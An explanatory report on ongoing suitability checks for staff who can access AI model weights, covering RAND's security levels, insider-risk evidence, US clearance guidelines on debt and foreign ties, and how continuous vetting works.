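# Ongoing suitability checks for staff with access to AI model weights

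## Why one check at hiring is not enough

A suitability check is a judgement about whether to trust a person with something valuable. Most employers make it once, when they hire. Governments that grant access to secrets, operators of nuclear power stations and some banks keep making it for as long as the person has access. The companies that build the most advanced AI models now have to decide how far to do the same, because some of their staff can reach files that would let anyone who copied them run the models.

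### Model weights and the people who can reach them

An AI model like those behind current chatbots and software agents consists largely of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model works well. Anyone with a copy of the weights, enough computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture (its structure before training begins) can run the model.

Making the weights costs far more than using them. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief who copies the weights doesn't need the training data, computing and research that went into making them. The thief would still need to know the model's architecture, but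 RAND thought it might be possible to infer that from the weights.

Unlike ordinary theft, copying leaves the original file in place and the model goes on serving customers, so the owner may learn of the loss only from system logs or when the copy turns up somewhere else. A bank can sometimes recall a payment and a company can replace a stolen password, but a developer cannot take the weights back from someone who holds them or find out how many further copies exist. The restrictions and monitoring that the developer applies to its own service do not come with the file. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A stolen copy loses commercial value as newer models overtake it, but it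 keeps any dangerous uses it has.

Stealing a model's weights requires access to the file. The weights of a leading model already took up terabytes in 2024, which is too much for anyone to memorise and makes a copy easier to notice on its way out. Research know-how is much harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that people can convey some of it in a brief conversation, whereas weights form a single digital artefact.

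Quite a few people can access a model's weights. RAND considered five settings in which a company has to protect them: training, research on trained models, the company's own internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organisation runs for itself. The people with access include the engineers who run training, the researchers who adjust finished models, the engineers who serve the model to users, the administrators of the underlying storage and cloud systems, and the security staff who control keys and permissions. Some of them never work on AI itself. Contractors may also have access, as may a customer's employees if the customer runs its own installation. The speaker in *Security*, a presentation on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, but expected the practice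 to become less common.

RAND's interviewees disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to model weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested easing the conflict by giving staff a restricted interface that lets them use the model without copying it, since most work with a model does not require being able to read out the full weights. The number of people with access determines how many a company would have to check for ongoing suitability.

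### The attackers each security level addresses

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank the protection of model weights by the kind of attacker a system could probably defeat. Each level includes all the measures of the level below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority attacks |
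| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal hacker groups; industrial spies; disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored hacker groups; many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations to which the strongest states give priority |

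RAND's security levels first include insiders among the threats at SL3, where the benchmark adds an insider threat programme. RAND left them out at SL2, though it warned that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. It grouped disgruntled employees with crime syndicates because defending against either takes a comparable investment. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

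States can also work through insiders. RAND's catalogue of ways to steal weights includes a human intelligence category, which covers bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. A check at hiring is most relevant to the placed candidate, but someone who passed it honestly can be bribed or extorted years later. The 32 experts RAND interviewed, including eight senior security staff from leading AI companies, differed widely on how feasible such methods are but largely agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

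### Insiders, screening and monitoring

Writers on security use the word "insider" in a narrow and a broad sense. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the narrow sense, defining a human insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The British government's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), since renamed the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), long used a similar definition. Its *Reducing Insider Risk* defines an insider as someone who exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, and who may be an employee, a contractor or a business partner. The agency changed its definition in 2023. In the broad sense, an insider is anyone with authorised access who could misuse it. The broad sense suits a discussion of checks better, because an employer does not know in advance who will betray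 it, and most of the people it checks never will.

Initial screening covers the checks an employer makes before a person first receives access. The employer typically verifies identity, criminal record, education and work history, and may look for serious financial trouble or links to hostile groups. Screening can fail outright, as it did when North Korean technology workers obtained remote jobs under false identities. Continuing suitability checks assess, on current facts, whether a person who already has access should keep it. Activity monitoring records what people do on company systems. CPNI's *Risk assessment for personnel security* (2009) lists updates to pre-employment checks and protective monitoring as separate measures for existing staff.

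Suppose an engineer passes every check at hiring, works well for four years, then falls heavily into debt and is offered money for a copy of a model. The screening was sound, but neither the debt nor the offer existed at the time. Activity monitoring has little to record until the engineer does something unusual on the company's systems. A continuing check could reveal the debt or the offer earlier, perhaps because the engineer reports it. It would also reveal the debts of many colleagues who would never steal anything, so someone has to judge what the information means.

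Martin and Mercer divide personnel security, the protection of an organisation against its own trusted people, into pre-trust measures, in-trust measures and foundations. Pre-trust measures, mainly screening, come before the decision to trust someone. In-trust measures apply once the person has access. They include confidential channels for colleagues to raise concerns, software that looks for unusual behaviour or data leaving the network, and "aftercare", meaning continued attention to a person's reliability and welfare. Foundations, such as governance and culture, support the other two. Activity monitoring and continuing suitability checks are easy to confuse because both are in-trust measures, but a company could have excellent monitoring software and still have nobody responsible for asking whether a trusted employee's life has changed.

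Much of the relevant information passes through ordinary working relationships. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015), an infographic for employers, notes that line managers are often the first to notice unusual behaviour and can step in before a problem becomes serious. Staff will not use a reporting channel they distrust, even if the written policy requires it.

### When insiders turn

The main argument for repeating checks is that people can become a threat after they are hired. In April 2013, CPNI reported the main findings of its Insider Data Collection Study, which reviewed cases of insider acts from the UK and overseas. Deliberate infiltration accounted for just 6 per cent of the incidents, according to *An outsider's perspective on insider risk*, an article in a British police science magazine. NPSA's infographic highlights employees in the study who joined without malicious intent and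 whose loyalties later changed. Martin and Mercer likewise write that most known human insiders became active after joining.

Taken at face value, the figure means that people who did not take the job in order to do harm caused about 94 in every 100 incidents. The study does not include applicants whom screening turned away or deterred, so the share of infiltrators could be low because screening works or because few people tried. Screening may also keep out some applicants who mean no harm but whose history suggests they would be easy to corrupt. Still, most of the recorded harm came from people whose intentions at the time of hiring would have given an employer no reason to refuse them.

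Some causes of insider acts arise only after hiring. NPSA's infographic lists personal problems, declining work performance and uncertainty about employment among the factors that raise the risk. It gives as much space to the employer's faults, including poor management and ineffective grievance procedures. Martin, a former head of CPNI, objects to talk of "rotten apples" because it places the risk entirely in the individual and ignores how the workplace affects people.

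Rosalind Searle, a psychologist at the University of Glasgow, described an example in *In Pursuit of Insider Risk*, a recorded discussion hosted by CREST, a British security research centre. Colleagues at a scientific organisation coped with a difficult co-worker by making jokes that gave the person an identity as "007". Searle said the nickname finally made the person fit in, but also primed the behaviour that later made them a serious insider threat. Managers changed, and nobody saw where the behaviour was heading. Screening might have helped, because there were red flags from the start, but much of what mattered happened after hiring and came from the organisation itself.

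In other cases the employer had the warning but did not use it well. NPSA's *Monitoring and assessment* reports that in some organisations in the CPNI study, one department knew about troubling behaviour and did not tell the others. The delay allowed some insiders to act and others to continue for longer. Nidal Hasan, the US Army psychiatrist who killed 13 people at Fort Hood, had openly supported extremist beliefs and sent alarming emails about martyrdom, yet the Army had recently promoted him. These cases are fairly strong evidence for reviewing trusted people again, but weaker evidence for collecting more information, because the employers failed to share and assess what people already knew.

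Repeating the hiring check does not solve the problem by itself either. After Wayne Couzens, a serving Metropolitan Police officer, murdered Sarah Everard, a review led to an integrity screening of more than 307,000 police personnel in January 2024. Martin commented that screening could not deal with the whole problem. A records search finds only what has already been recorded, which may not include a grievance, a private debt or an approach from a stranger.

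### What a collection of known cases leaves out

The CPNI study covers only cases that were discovered. Martin and Mercer argue that capable insiders hide what they do and the best may never be found, so organisations underestimate the problem by mistaking a lack of evidence for a lack of insiders. In the CREST discussion, Martin recalled spies who had worked inside high-security agencies for years, sometimes decades, before anyone found them. Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) faced the same limitation in *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, which covers US Defense Department cases from 1985 to 2017 and could not include thefts that nobody had noticed.

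The missing cases probably differ from the known ones, because an agent trained and placed by a foreign intelligence service should be harder to catch than an angry employee acting alone. The true share of infiltrators may therefore well exceed 6 per cent. The count also treats all incidents alike, however much harm they did. Martin and Mercer think that insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power have the greatest potential for harm. Such people could be involved in few incidents and still cause much of the damage, so the average case may be a poor guide for a company that fears a state will try to steal its weights.

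A collection of insider cases also provides little information about other staff. Even if many insiders had money troubles, an employer would need to know how many honest colleagues had them too before treating debt as a warning. The cases also date from 2013 and earlier and come from employers quite unlike an AI company. Martin himself describes the evidence behind personnel security as thin, and much of the practice as based on custom and assumption. The finding that many insiders turn after joining seems more reliable than the exact percentage because it fits what is known about people's lives. NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security guidance* notes that circumstances and attitudes change, gradually or in response to events. The timing of past betrayals does not show whether checks after hiring catch that change in time.

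Early detection matters more for model weights than for most things an employer protects. An auditor who finds a fraud halfway through can stop the rest of it and perhaps recover some of the money, but once someone has copied a model's weights, an investigator can identify the culprit but not recover the weights. A useful check therefore has to pick up changes in a person's life or loyalties before a theft, even though most of these changes will lead to no harm. AI developers, and the governments that may regulate them, need to know whether an employer can notice such changes in time and act on them fairly.

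## What suitability means and how a judgement of it is revised

Suitability is a judgement that a person's character, conduct and circumstances make it acceptable to trust them with a particular job or asset. It depends on the job or asset as well as the person, so an engineer can be suitable to maintain a company's website but unsuitable to have access to its model weights. A company that found someone suitable in 2023 based that judgement on the facts at the time.

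The US government has detailed written rules for this judgement, one set for holding a federal job and another for access to classified information.

### Suitability for a job and eligibility for secrets

The employment rules appear in the eCFR's *Part 731—Suitability and Fitness*, the eCFR being the government's online edition of its regulations. The official who applies them has to decide whether a person's character or conduct may harm the integrity or efficiency of the public service. For the competitive civil service, which fills most federal posts, the official may consider only ten factors:

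- misconduct or negligence at work
- criminal conduct
- lying to get the job
- other dishonest conduct
- failure to meet financial or civil legal obligations
- excessive drinking
- illegal drug use
- acts designed to overthrow the government by force
- violent conduct
- any legal bar to holding the post

The official then weighs factors such as how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age at the time and any signs of rehabilitation. The *Suitability and Fitness Processing Manual* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, also requires a connection between the conduct and the job.

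The Director of National Intelligence, as Security Executive Agent, issued the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (SEAD 4) in 2017. They cover people who need a security clearance and people in "sensitive" positions, from which someone could materially damage national security without seeing a classified document. The Department of Energy applies the same guidelines to access to special nuclear material, such as plutonium, so they already protect dangerous assets as well as information. Eligibility alone does not give someone access to classified information. According to *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, an agency must also grant the clearance, and the person must need the particular information for their work.

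The employment rules deal almost entirely with what a person has done, whereas the clearance guidelines also deal with what might happen to them. A sick parent in a foreign country falls under none of the ten employment factors but can matter a great deal to a clearance, because somebody might use the parent to put pressure on the person. An employer that fears coercion also has to ask what might happen to its staff.

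Neither judgement is a test of loyalty alone. Allegiance is one of thirteen areas in the clearance guidelines, and according to the guidelines no positive test for it exists. A loyal person may be a poor risk if a criminal group is threatening their child. Competence has even less to do with suitability. OPM excludes poor performance and missing qualifications from its misconduct factor, and its *Implementation Guide* (2026) tells agencies that weak performance becomes a suitability matter only when it amounts to serious negligence. Honesty comes closest to suitability, and OPM accepts no mitigation for a deliberate, material lie in a job application. But an honest person can have debts they cannot pay, and being open about them does not remove the temptation to accept money.

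Until 30 July 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) could take a suitability action against an established employee only for deception in getting the job. A new rule lets it act on conduct after hiring under any of the ten suitability factors, once the employing agency refers the case. The new rule covers more than 1.35 million federal staff, according to the magazine Government Executive (2026). Agencies could already discipline or dismiss people for misconduct through other procedures. Still, suitability in the narrow federal sense was largely an entry test until 2026, while the clearance guidelines have applied the same criteria to new and existing staff since 2017.

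### The thirteen areas of concern

Each of the thirteen guidelines has three parts: a statement of why the area matters, a list of facts that could raise a concern, and a list of facts that could lessen it. The examples below are a few from each list.

| Area | A fact that raises concern | A fact that lessens it |
|---|---|---|
| Allegiance to the United States | Supporting espionage or sabotage | The person did not know a group's unlawful aims and left on learning them |
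| Foreign influence | Contact with a relative abroad that increases the risk of pressure | Contact too casual and rare to create much risk |
| Foreign preference | Failing to report a foreign passport | Dual citizenship that comes only from a parent |
| Sexual behaviour | Behaviour that exposes the person to coercion | Nobody could any longer use it for coercion |
| Personal conduct | Deliberately leaving facts off a security form | Correcting the form before anyone raises the matter |
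| Financial considerations | Inability to pay debts | Keeping to a good-faith repayment plan |
| Alcohol consumption | Drink-driving | Completing treatment and staying with its advice |
| Drug involvement | A positive test for an illegal drug | An established pattern of abstinence |
| Psychological conditions | Abandoning treatment for a condition that may impair judgement | A recent professional opinion that the condition is under control |
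| Criminal conduct | A pattern of minor offences | No reliable evidence that the person committed the offence |
| Handling protected information | Storing it in an unauthorised place | Inadequate training caused the breach |
| Outside activities | Working for a foreign organisation | Ending the work on learning of the conflict |
| Use of information technology | Breaking into a computer system | An accident, followed by a prompt report and correction |

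The adjudicator is the trained official who decides the case. Under the "whole person" rule, they must consider all available and reliable information, past and present, favourable and unfavourable, and reach an overall common-sense judgement rather than add up a score. Under the guidelines, the adjudicator considers how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age and motive, whether the person acted voluntarily, whether they have changed, how likely they are to repeat the conduct, and the potential for pressure or coercion.

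Adjudicators can decide against someone because of one sufficiently bad fact, even if the rest of their record is spotless, or because of a series of smaller lapses that would not be enough individually. They may not hold mental health counselling alone against someone, or act solely on an examiner's reading of a polygraph (lie detector) test.

### Debt and foreign ties

The financial guideline is based on several worries. Failure to pay debts may suggest poor self-control or an unwillingness to follow rules. It may also be a symptom of another problem, such as gambling or addiction. Someone short of money may be tempted to raise it illegally, and unexplained money may be a sign that a person has already done so.

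The guideline lists nine kinds of fact that can raise a financial concern. Four relate to debt and spending: being unable to pay debts, being unwilling to pay them, having a history of missed obligations, and consistently living beyond one's means. Three more are fraud or embezzlement, failure to file or pay taxes, and wealth that known income cannot explain. The last two are borrowing or making large transactions to pay for gambling, and hiding gambling losses.

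Against these stand seven mitigating conditions:

- The problem is old, rare or unlikely to recur.
- Events largely beyond the person's control caused it, such as redundancy, illness, divorce or identity theft, and the person acted responsibly.
- The person is getting financial counselling from a credible source, and there are clear signs that the problem is coming under control.
- The person has started a good-faith effort to repay and is keeping to it.
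- The person has reasonable, documented grounds to dispute the debt.
- The unexplained wealth turns out to be lawful.
- The person has agreed arrangements with the tax authority and is following them.

Someone whose debts came from bad luck, such as a divorce, must also have dealt with them responsibly. The guideline rests on the assumption that debt predicts misconduct, which is an empirical question.

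The foreign-influence guideline covers two concerns, divided loyalty and vulnerability to pressure, and the second applies even to someone with no sympathy for the foreign government. Contact with foreign relatives, friends or colleagues, or sharing a home with someone, counts only if it creates a heightened risk of exploitation or coercion. An adjudicator also looks for substantial property or business interests abroad, connections that could conflict with the duty to protect information, and conduct, especially while travelling, that leaves a person open to pressure. Failing to report a contact when required can raise a concern, as can unauthorised association with a foreign intelligence service, signs that foreigners are trying to make the person more vulnerable, and warnings from counterintelligence. The adjudicator considers which country is involved, particularly whether it is known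 to target Americans for sensitive information.

Six conditions can reduce the concern. The relationship and the country may make a conflict unlikely, or the person's ties to the United States may be deep enough that they can be expected to put American interests first. The contact may be casual and infrequent, or part of official business. The person may have promptly reported contacts, requests and threats. Any foreign property may be too small or routine for anyone to use it to influence them.

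The two lists differ in how much the person can do about the problems on them. Someone in debt can see a counsellor, agree a repayment plan and keep to it, whereas someone with a vulnerable parent abroad can report the situation but cannot resolve it.

### Who bears the burden when facts change

Federal agencies must assess new information about people they already trust, whether it arrives through an automated alert or from the person concerned. The ODNI and OPM's *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards* require them to decide whether to investigate further and whether the earlier judgement still stands. (ODNI is the office of the Director of National Intelligence.)

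For someone who already has eligibility, SEAD 4 gives the adjudicator six extra points to consider:

- whether the person volunteered the information
- whether they answered questions truthfully and completely
- whether they sought help and followed professional advice
- whether they have resolved the concern or probably will
- whether their behaviour has improved
- whether to suspend their eligibility until there is a decision

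Five of the six concern the person's response to the problem, which gives staff a reason to come forward early.

The adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. The same standard applies to a new applicant and to an employee with ten years of good service, since continued eligibility must also be "clearly consistent with the interests of the United States". In effect, the burden of proof falls on the employee, who can lose access without anyone showing that they did something wrong.

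The employment rules put much more of the burden on the agency. OPM tells agencies that an alert is not evidence and that they must corroborate it from sources such as court or employment records before they act. An agency also may not clear someone and later find them unsuitable based solely on conduct it already knew about. If an employee is arrested for fraud, the law presumes them innocent, and an official applying the employment rules normally has to wait for the court before deciding what the charge means for suitability. Under the clearance guidelines, a credible allegation can raise a concern even without a charge, and the adjudicator can consider suspending access in the meantime. The clearance guidelines' stricter approach is easier to defend when the decision is about access to something irreplaceable than when it is about a person's whole livelihood.

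### From no action to removal

A review can end with no action, because the alert was wrong or the change doesn't matter, or with help for the staff member. SEAD 4 doesn't list help as a formal outcome, but it counts counselling, treatment and debt advice in a person's favour, and an employer can arrange all three. OPM's manual cites an executive order under which agencies need not discipline employees who voluntarily seek help for drug use and then stop using drugs.

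If a concern is real but not serious enough for revocation, the adjudicator can continue eligibility with a warning. If it is more serious but manageable, they can attach conditions, such as extra monitoring, limits on access, regular financial statements or counselling sessions. OPM describes a similar arrangement for employment, in which an agency continues to employ someone with an outstanding debt and checks, perhaps every six months, that they are still repaying it.

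While a case is open, OPM suggests that agencies restrict the person's access, move them temporarily to lower-risk duties or place them on administrative leave, depending on the seriousness of the conduct, the continuing risk and the systems the person can reach. These steps come before any finding, so they should not imply guilt.

The most severe outcomes are revocation of clearance eligibility and removal from the job. Federal suitability actions are limited to removal, cancellation of eligibility for appointment, and a bar on federal employment for up to three years at a time. Reprimands, demotions and disciplinary suspensions fall under ordinary employment procedures. Someone who loses a clearance can also lose their job, because many posts require one.

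An AI developer would often have a less drastic choice, such as moving an engineer to the restricted interface that RAND proposed.

### One engineer over three years

A hypothetical engineer at an AI company has permission to read the weights of its most advanced model. When she passes her initial screening, she is married, has no debts, and phones her father in another country a few times a year. In her first year, she divorces. In her second, legal fees and the rent on a new flat leave her $70,000 in debt, and she misses four payments. In her third, her father has a stroke, and she flies out three times and starts paying for his care. The clearance guidelines do not bind a private company with no classified work, but the company can use them to reason through her case.

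The divorce alone calls for no security action, though a considerate manager might offer her some time off. Divorce is not a concern under any of the thirteen guidelines, and the financial guideline mentions it only as a possible excuse for debt.

The $70,000 debt alone raises a concern, since she has been unable to pay what she owes. Its cause was largely outside her control, so the judgement depends on how she responded. If she contacted her creditors, took advice and has kept to a repayment plan, an adjudicator could reasonably find the concern mitigated. The concern would be much more serious if she ignored the letters for a year.

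Her father's illness is harder to judge. He already lived abroad when the company hired her, so that is not new information. But she is now in constant contact with him, so the mitigating condition for casual and infrequent contact no longer applies, and he depends on carers and officials whom she cannot control. The risk depends heavily on the country and on whether anyone there has shown an interest in her work. For most countries, the proper response would be to note her report and tell her whom to call if somebody approaches her.

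The three changes affect one another. The cost of care may wreck the repayment plan that had settled the concern about her debt. The same outsider could now use her need for money to tempt her and her father's dependence to threaten her. Someone might even raise the divorce again, arguing that it weakened her ties at home, though that seems little reason to doubt her.

The personal-conduct guideline lets an adjudicator combine several lesser items into a finding of poor judgement or unreliability. That works for a series of lies or broken rules, but it should not be applied to her three misfortunes, which do not make her unreliable. They do increase the pressure somebody could put on her, and the company's response should address that.

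Suppose she reported both the debt and the illness herself and answered every question. The company could pay for a debt adviser, lend her money for the care and give her leave to travel. It could also move her for six months, on the same pay, to work that does not need direct access to the weights, and then review the arrangement. The move would protect her too, because there is less to gain by threatening someone who cannot copy the weights. It would be a mistake to present the move as a punishment or to let it become permanent by default.

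The answer changes if she hid the missed payments and denied them when asked. It also changes if the whole debt disappears one month and she won't explain how. The guideline treats unexplained money as a concern in its own right, though a reviewer who looked only for debt would take the change as good news. It would be reasonable to suspend her access while someone finds out where the money came from. If she inherited it, the matter could be settled in a day.

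### Prediction and moral judgement

Critics can fairly object that a finding of unsuitability mixes a prediction about someone's behaviour with a judgement of their character. The financial guideline includes both a prediction, the greater risk of illegal acts, and a criticism, "frivolous or irresponsible spending". The two can conflict. Someone who can pay their debts but refuses to is more blameworthy than someone who is desperate and cannot, but the desperate person may be more tempted by a bribe. The mitigating conditions still favour the desperate person.

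One defence of considering blame is that it could help predict behaviour, since someone who ignores obligations to creditors may also ignore obligations to an employer. Another is that a purely predictive system would remove people for being ill, bereaved or poor, which most of us would think unfair even if it worked. I find the second defence stronger, though accepting it means admitting that the judgement is partly moral.

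Different adjudicators can reach different results on the same facts. Walsh and colleagues note that one agency may accept a risk that another rejects, because their missions differ. OPM deliberately declines to put numbers on words such as "pattern" and "infrequent", so two careful officials can disagree about the same file without either breaking a rule. Researchers could test consistency directly by giving several adjudicators identical files and counting how often they agree. Even perfect agreement would not show that the adjudicators were right, because nobody can observe how the people they turned down would have behaved in the job.

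The usual reply is that written criteria and appeals keep personal prejudice in check, and the criteria partly do. An official must tie a decision to a listed factor, and SEAD 4 forbids discrimination on grounds including race, religion, national origin and sexual orientation. Under the employment rules, the person receives written reasons at least 30 days before any action, can see the material they are based on and can answer in writing. The official who makes the final decision may not privately discuss the merits with the official who proposed the action.

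Suitability appeals offer less reassurance since they moved, on 2 September 2026, from the Merit Systems Protection Board, a separate agency, to OPM itself. OPM now decides whether to remove an established employee on suitability grounds and also hears the appeal, and its manual provides for no judicial review. OPM (2026) justified the change on grounds of efficiency, rigour and timeliness. Government Executive's *OPM finalizes ‘Nixonian’ rule centralizing and enabling some federal firings* (2026) had already reported that the earlier rule on conduct after appointment blocked most avenues for appeal.

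People with access to the most closely held secrets can have even fewer protections. The Air Force has ended in-person and online hearings for people appealing against the loss of access to its special access programmes, according to Dayton Daily News' *Air Force ends in-person hearings for 'Special Access Program' appeals*. A spokesperson said the change would save money and that a senior security official would still review all the relevant documents. Dan Meyer, a lawyer who works on such cases, told the newspaper that employees do not always know why they lost access: "Sometimes you're guessing." An employee who has to guess the reason cannot easily show that the concern is mistaken or already resolved.

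## How changed circumstances come to notice

Most events in people's lives give an employer no reason to reassess whether it can trust them. A change is relevant to suitability if it is new since the last judgement, it bears on a risk named in the criteria, and nobody has already considered it.

In the earlier hypothetical, the engineer's divorce is new but doesn't bear on any named risk. Her father's home abroad does, but the company knew about it when it hired her. His stroke meets all three conditions because he now depends on people she cannot control. Her first missed payments also meet them. Once a reviewer accepts her repayment plan, the debt stops being a relevant change, though it may stay in her credit records for years. It becomes a relevant change again if she abandons the plan.

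Sometimes an old fact comes to light, such as a conviction that an applicant left off a form. Nothing about the person has changed, but the employer judged them on incomplete facts and has to judge again.

It takes some care to tell whether someone has already considered a fact. A single unpaid debt can produce an entry in a credit file, then a court judgment, and a report from the person who owes it. An employer that treats these as three new problems will greatly overestimate how much has changed.

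### Four channels

An employer can learn of a change through rescreening, continuous vetting, self-reporting, or reports from colleagues and managers.

Rescreening repeats the background check at set intervals or after a set event, such as a move into a job with access to model weights, so it provides no new information between checks. A full rescreening can include interviews with the person and people who know them, which may reveal things that aren't in any database.

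In continuous vetting, computers repeatedly search records about a person and a human reviews what they find. This reveals changes sooner, but only those that leave a record the system can search. Arrests, court judgments and missed loan payments usually do, but threats and loans from friends do not.

An employer is most likely to learn of an approach from a stranger or a family crisis abroad through self-reporting, since often nobody else at work knows about it. Self-reporting depends on staff knowing what to report and expecting fair treatment if they do. People have the least reason to report a change when it embarrasses them or when somebody has frightened them into silence.

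Colleagues and managers see behaviour rather than records, and NPSA pointed out that line managers are often the first to notice something unusual. Colleagues and managers can also misread or dislike a person, so an employer should treat their reports as a reason to ask questions, not as findings.

### The arithmetic of delay

If an employer rescreens staff at fixed intervals, and a change in someone's circumstances is equally likely at any time between checks, the average wait from the change to the next check is half the interval. That is two and a half years with a five-year cycle and six months with a yearly one.

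Under the same assumption, the probability that the next check falls within s months of a change is s divided by the number of months between checks. For s = 3, that is 5 per cent on a five-year cycle and 25 per cent on a yearly one. If an employee took three months to go from a financial crisis to a theft, yearly rescreening would come too late three times out of four.

Changes in circumstances aren't spread evenly over time. Problems may cluster after a round of redundancies, for example, and an employer can find them sooner by making such an event a reason to check. The calculation also assumes that the check finds the change, but a check may miss a problem that began and ended since the last one.

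Continuous vetting shortens the wait between periodic reviews, but it still takes time for a record to appear and for staff to deal with it. For example, lenders generally do not report a missed payment to a credit bureau until it is at least 30 days late.

In an American case from 2021, an alert about an employee arrived the day after the incident that prompted it. The Department of War, then called the Department of Defense, said the alert came on 31 July and concerned an arrest warrant for attempted murder and felony assault. Stars and Stripes (2021), a newspaper for the US military, quoted William Lietzau, who then led the agency that runs the alert system, as saying that the alert came five and a half years before the employee's next scheduled reinvestigation. His agency confirmed with the police that the employee was the wanted person and gave them information that helped them make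 an arrest. The accounts describe an accusation, not a conviction. Officials also chose this example to show the system at its best. A warrant for a violent crime is among the most visible changes, so an employer can infer little from this case about how soon it would hear of gambling or a bribe.

### Continuous vetting in the United States, step by step

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out background investigations for most of the US government and makes 85 per cent of the government's security clearance decisions. According to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting* (2025), the agency continuously vetted about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025.

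**Enrolment and consent.** Under ODNI and OPM standards, an agency enrols a person in ongoing checks as soon as it has made a favourable decision about them. It must keep them enrolled until they leave, and then remove them. If someone works for two agencies, only one enrols them, so that the same record does not set off two alerts. The person consents by signing releases that let investigators obtain records, though people who need the clearance for their job have little choice. DCSA (2026) requires contractors' staff in national security positions to submit a new questionnaire, with releases, every five years.

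DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* lists criminal, terrorism and financial databases, as well as public records, as sources to search. Its diagram of the process also includes foreign travel, credit and eligibility. According to *Everything You Need to Know About Continuous Vetting*, an article on a recruitment site for people with clearances, some searches run at set times and some follow an event. Others work by subscription, so the data holder sends a notice when something new appears.

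The FBI's Rap Back service keeps a person's fingerprints and notifies the subscriber if the same prints come in later, for instance after an arrest. NISPPAC (2026), the minutes of a committee in which government agencies and their contractors discuss industrial security, describes how the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency is extending the service to contractors' staff. The first phase covers people whose fingerprints have been on file since May 2018, the second adds those with prints from June 2010 onwards, and the third covers everyone else.

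DCSA's systems compare the results with a list of thresholds and generate an alert when a result meets one. The recruitment site's article gives a misdemeanour arrest as an example of a result that does, so a threshold can be fairly low.

An analyst then confirms the alert by checking that the record concerns the right person, that it meets the threshold, and that nobody has already evaluated the information. Two people can share a name and a birthday, so matching by fingerprints is much safer than matching by personal details. The check for earlier evaluation stops an old debt from opening a new case each time it reappears.

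If the alert is valid, DCSA decides whether it deserves investigation. ODNI and OPM require immediate action when an alert suggests an imminent and serious threat to the person, to others or to a facility. The responsible agency must also notify any other agency the person works for.

Investigators and adjudicators gather facts, including those in the person's favour. They may need to speak to the person, which can take time. Jamison (2026) reports in a trade news article, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, that DCSA has had difficulty contacting some of the people whose records generate alerts.

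An adjudicator can uphold, suspend or revoke the clearance, according to DCSA (2022). The agency also describes working with people to deal with a problem before it grows.

If the engineer had held a clearance, her missed payments could have generated an alert in this way. If an analyst then found that she had already reported the debt and that a reviewer had accepted her repayment plan, the analyst could close the case the same day. If she had not reported it, the alert might be the first anyone at work had heard of the debt, and an investigator would have to ask her what had happened and what she was doing about it.

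### What continuous vetting replaced

Until recently the government reinvestigated people with clearances on a fixed schedule, nominally every five or ten years depending on the level, though backlogs lengthened the shorter interval. Jones, in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* (2026), cites a 2017 guide that put the interval at six years for Top Secret and ten for Secret. If changes in circumstances were spread evenly over those intervals, the average change would have happened three years before the next reinvestigation for Top Secret and five years before it for Secret.

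The change came through Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform programme begun in 2018. A 1995 presidential order still requires periodic reinvestigation, and a 2017 amendment added continuous evaluation. According to Jones, the government worked around the reinvestigation requirement in 2020 by treating enrolment in an adequate continuous vetting programme as compliance.

Agencies have almost stopped using periodic reinvestigations. They scheduled 7,716 between January and March 2025 but only 73 between April and June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials from several agencies that oversees the reform. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions.

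A reinvestigation can still follow when something serious turns up. The Department of Energy opens one only if it cannot resolve an alert or a self-report. According to the NISPPAC minutes, the department's contractors accounted for 409 completed reinvestigations in the first quarter of 2025 and 50 in the fourth.

The government now learns of changes faster but in less depth. The old reinvestigation for Top Secret clearances included interviews, in which an interviewer could hear about a troubled marriage or a new friend who asked too many questions, and a records search cannot find either. The five-year questionnaire recovers some of this information, but only through the person's own account.

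### Where the reform stands in 2026

By the end of June 2026, agencies had enrolled 78 per cent of the vetted workforce, up from 74 per cent three months earlier. *Federal Workforce* (2025), by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that all national security personnel, including people with access to secrets, were already in the system. Those missing mostly hold other jobs, including "public trust" posts, whose holders could damage public confidence but not national security. Enrolment for public trust posts stood at 54 per cent. The Performance Accountability Council expects everyone to be in the system by September 2028.

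Enrolment figures don't show how thorough the checks are, because the system has three stages (1.25, 1.5 and 2.0) and the later ones draw on more sources of information. The national security workforce is at 1.5, and the council does not expect it to reach 2.0 until the 2028 fiscal year. In its latest report, the council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor" because delays in improving continuous vetting limit what it can do.

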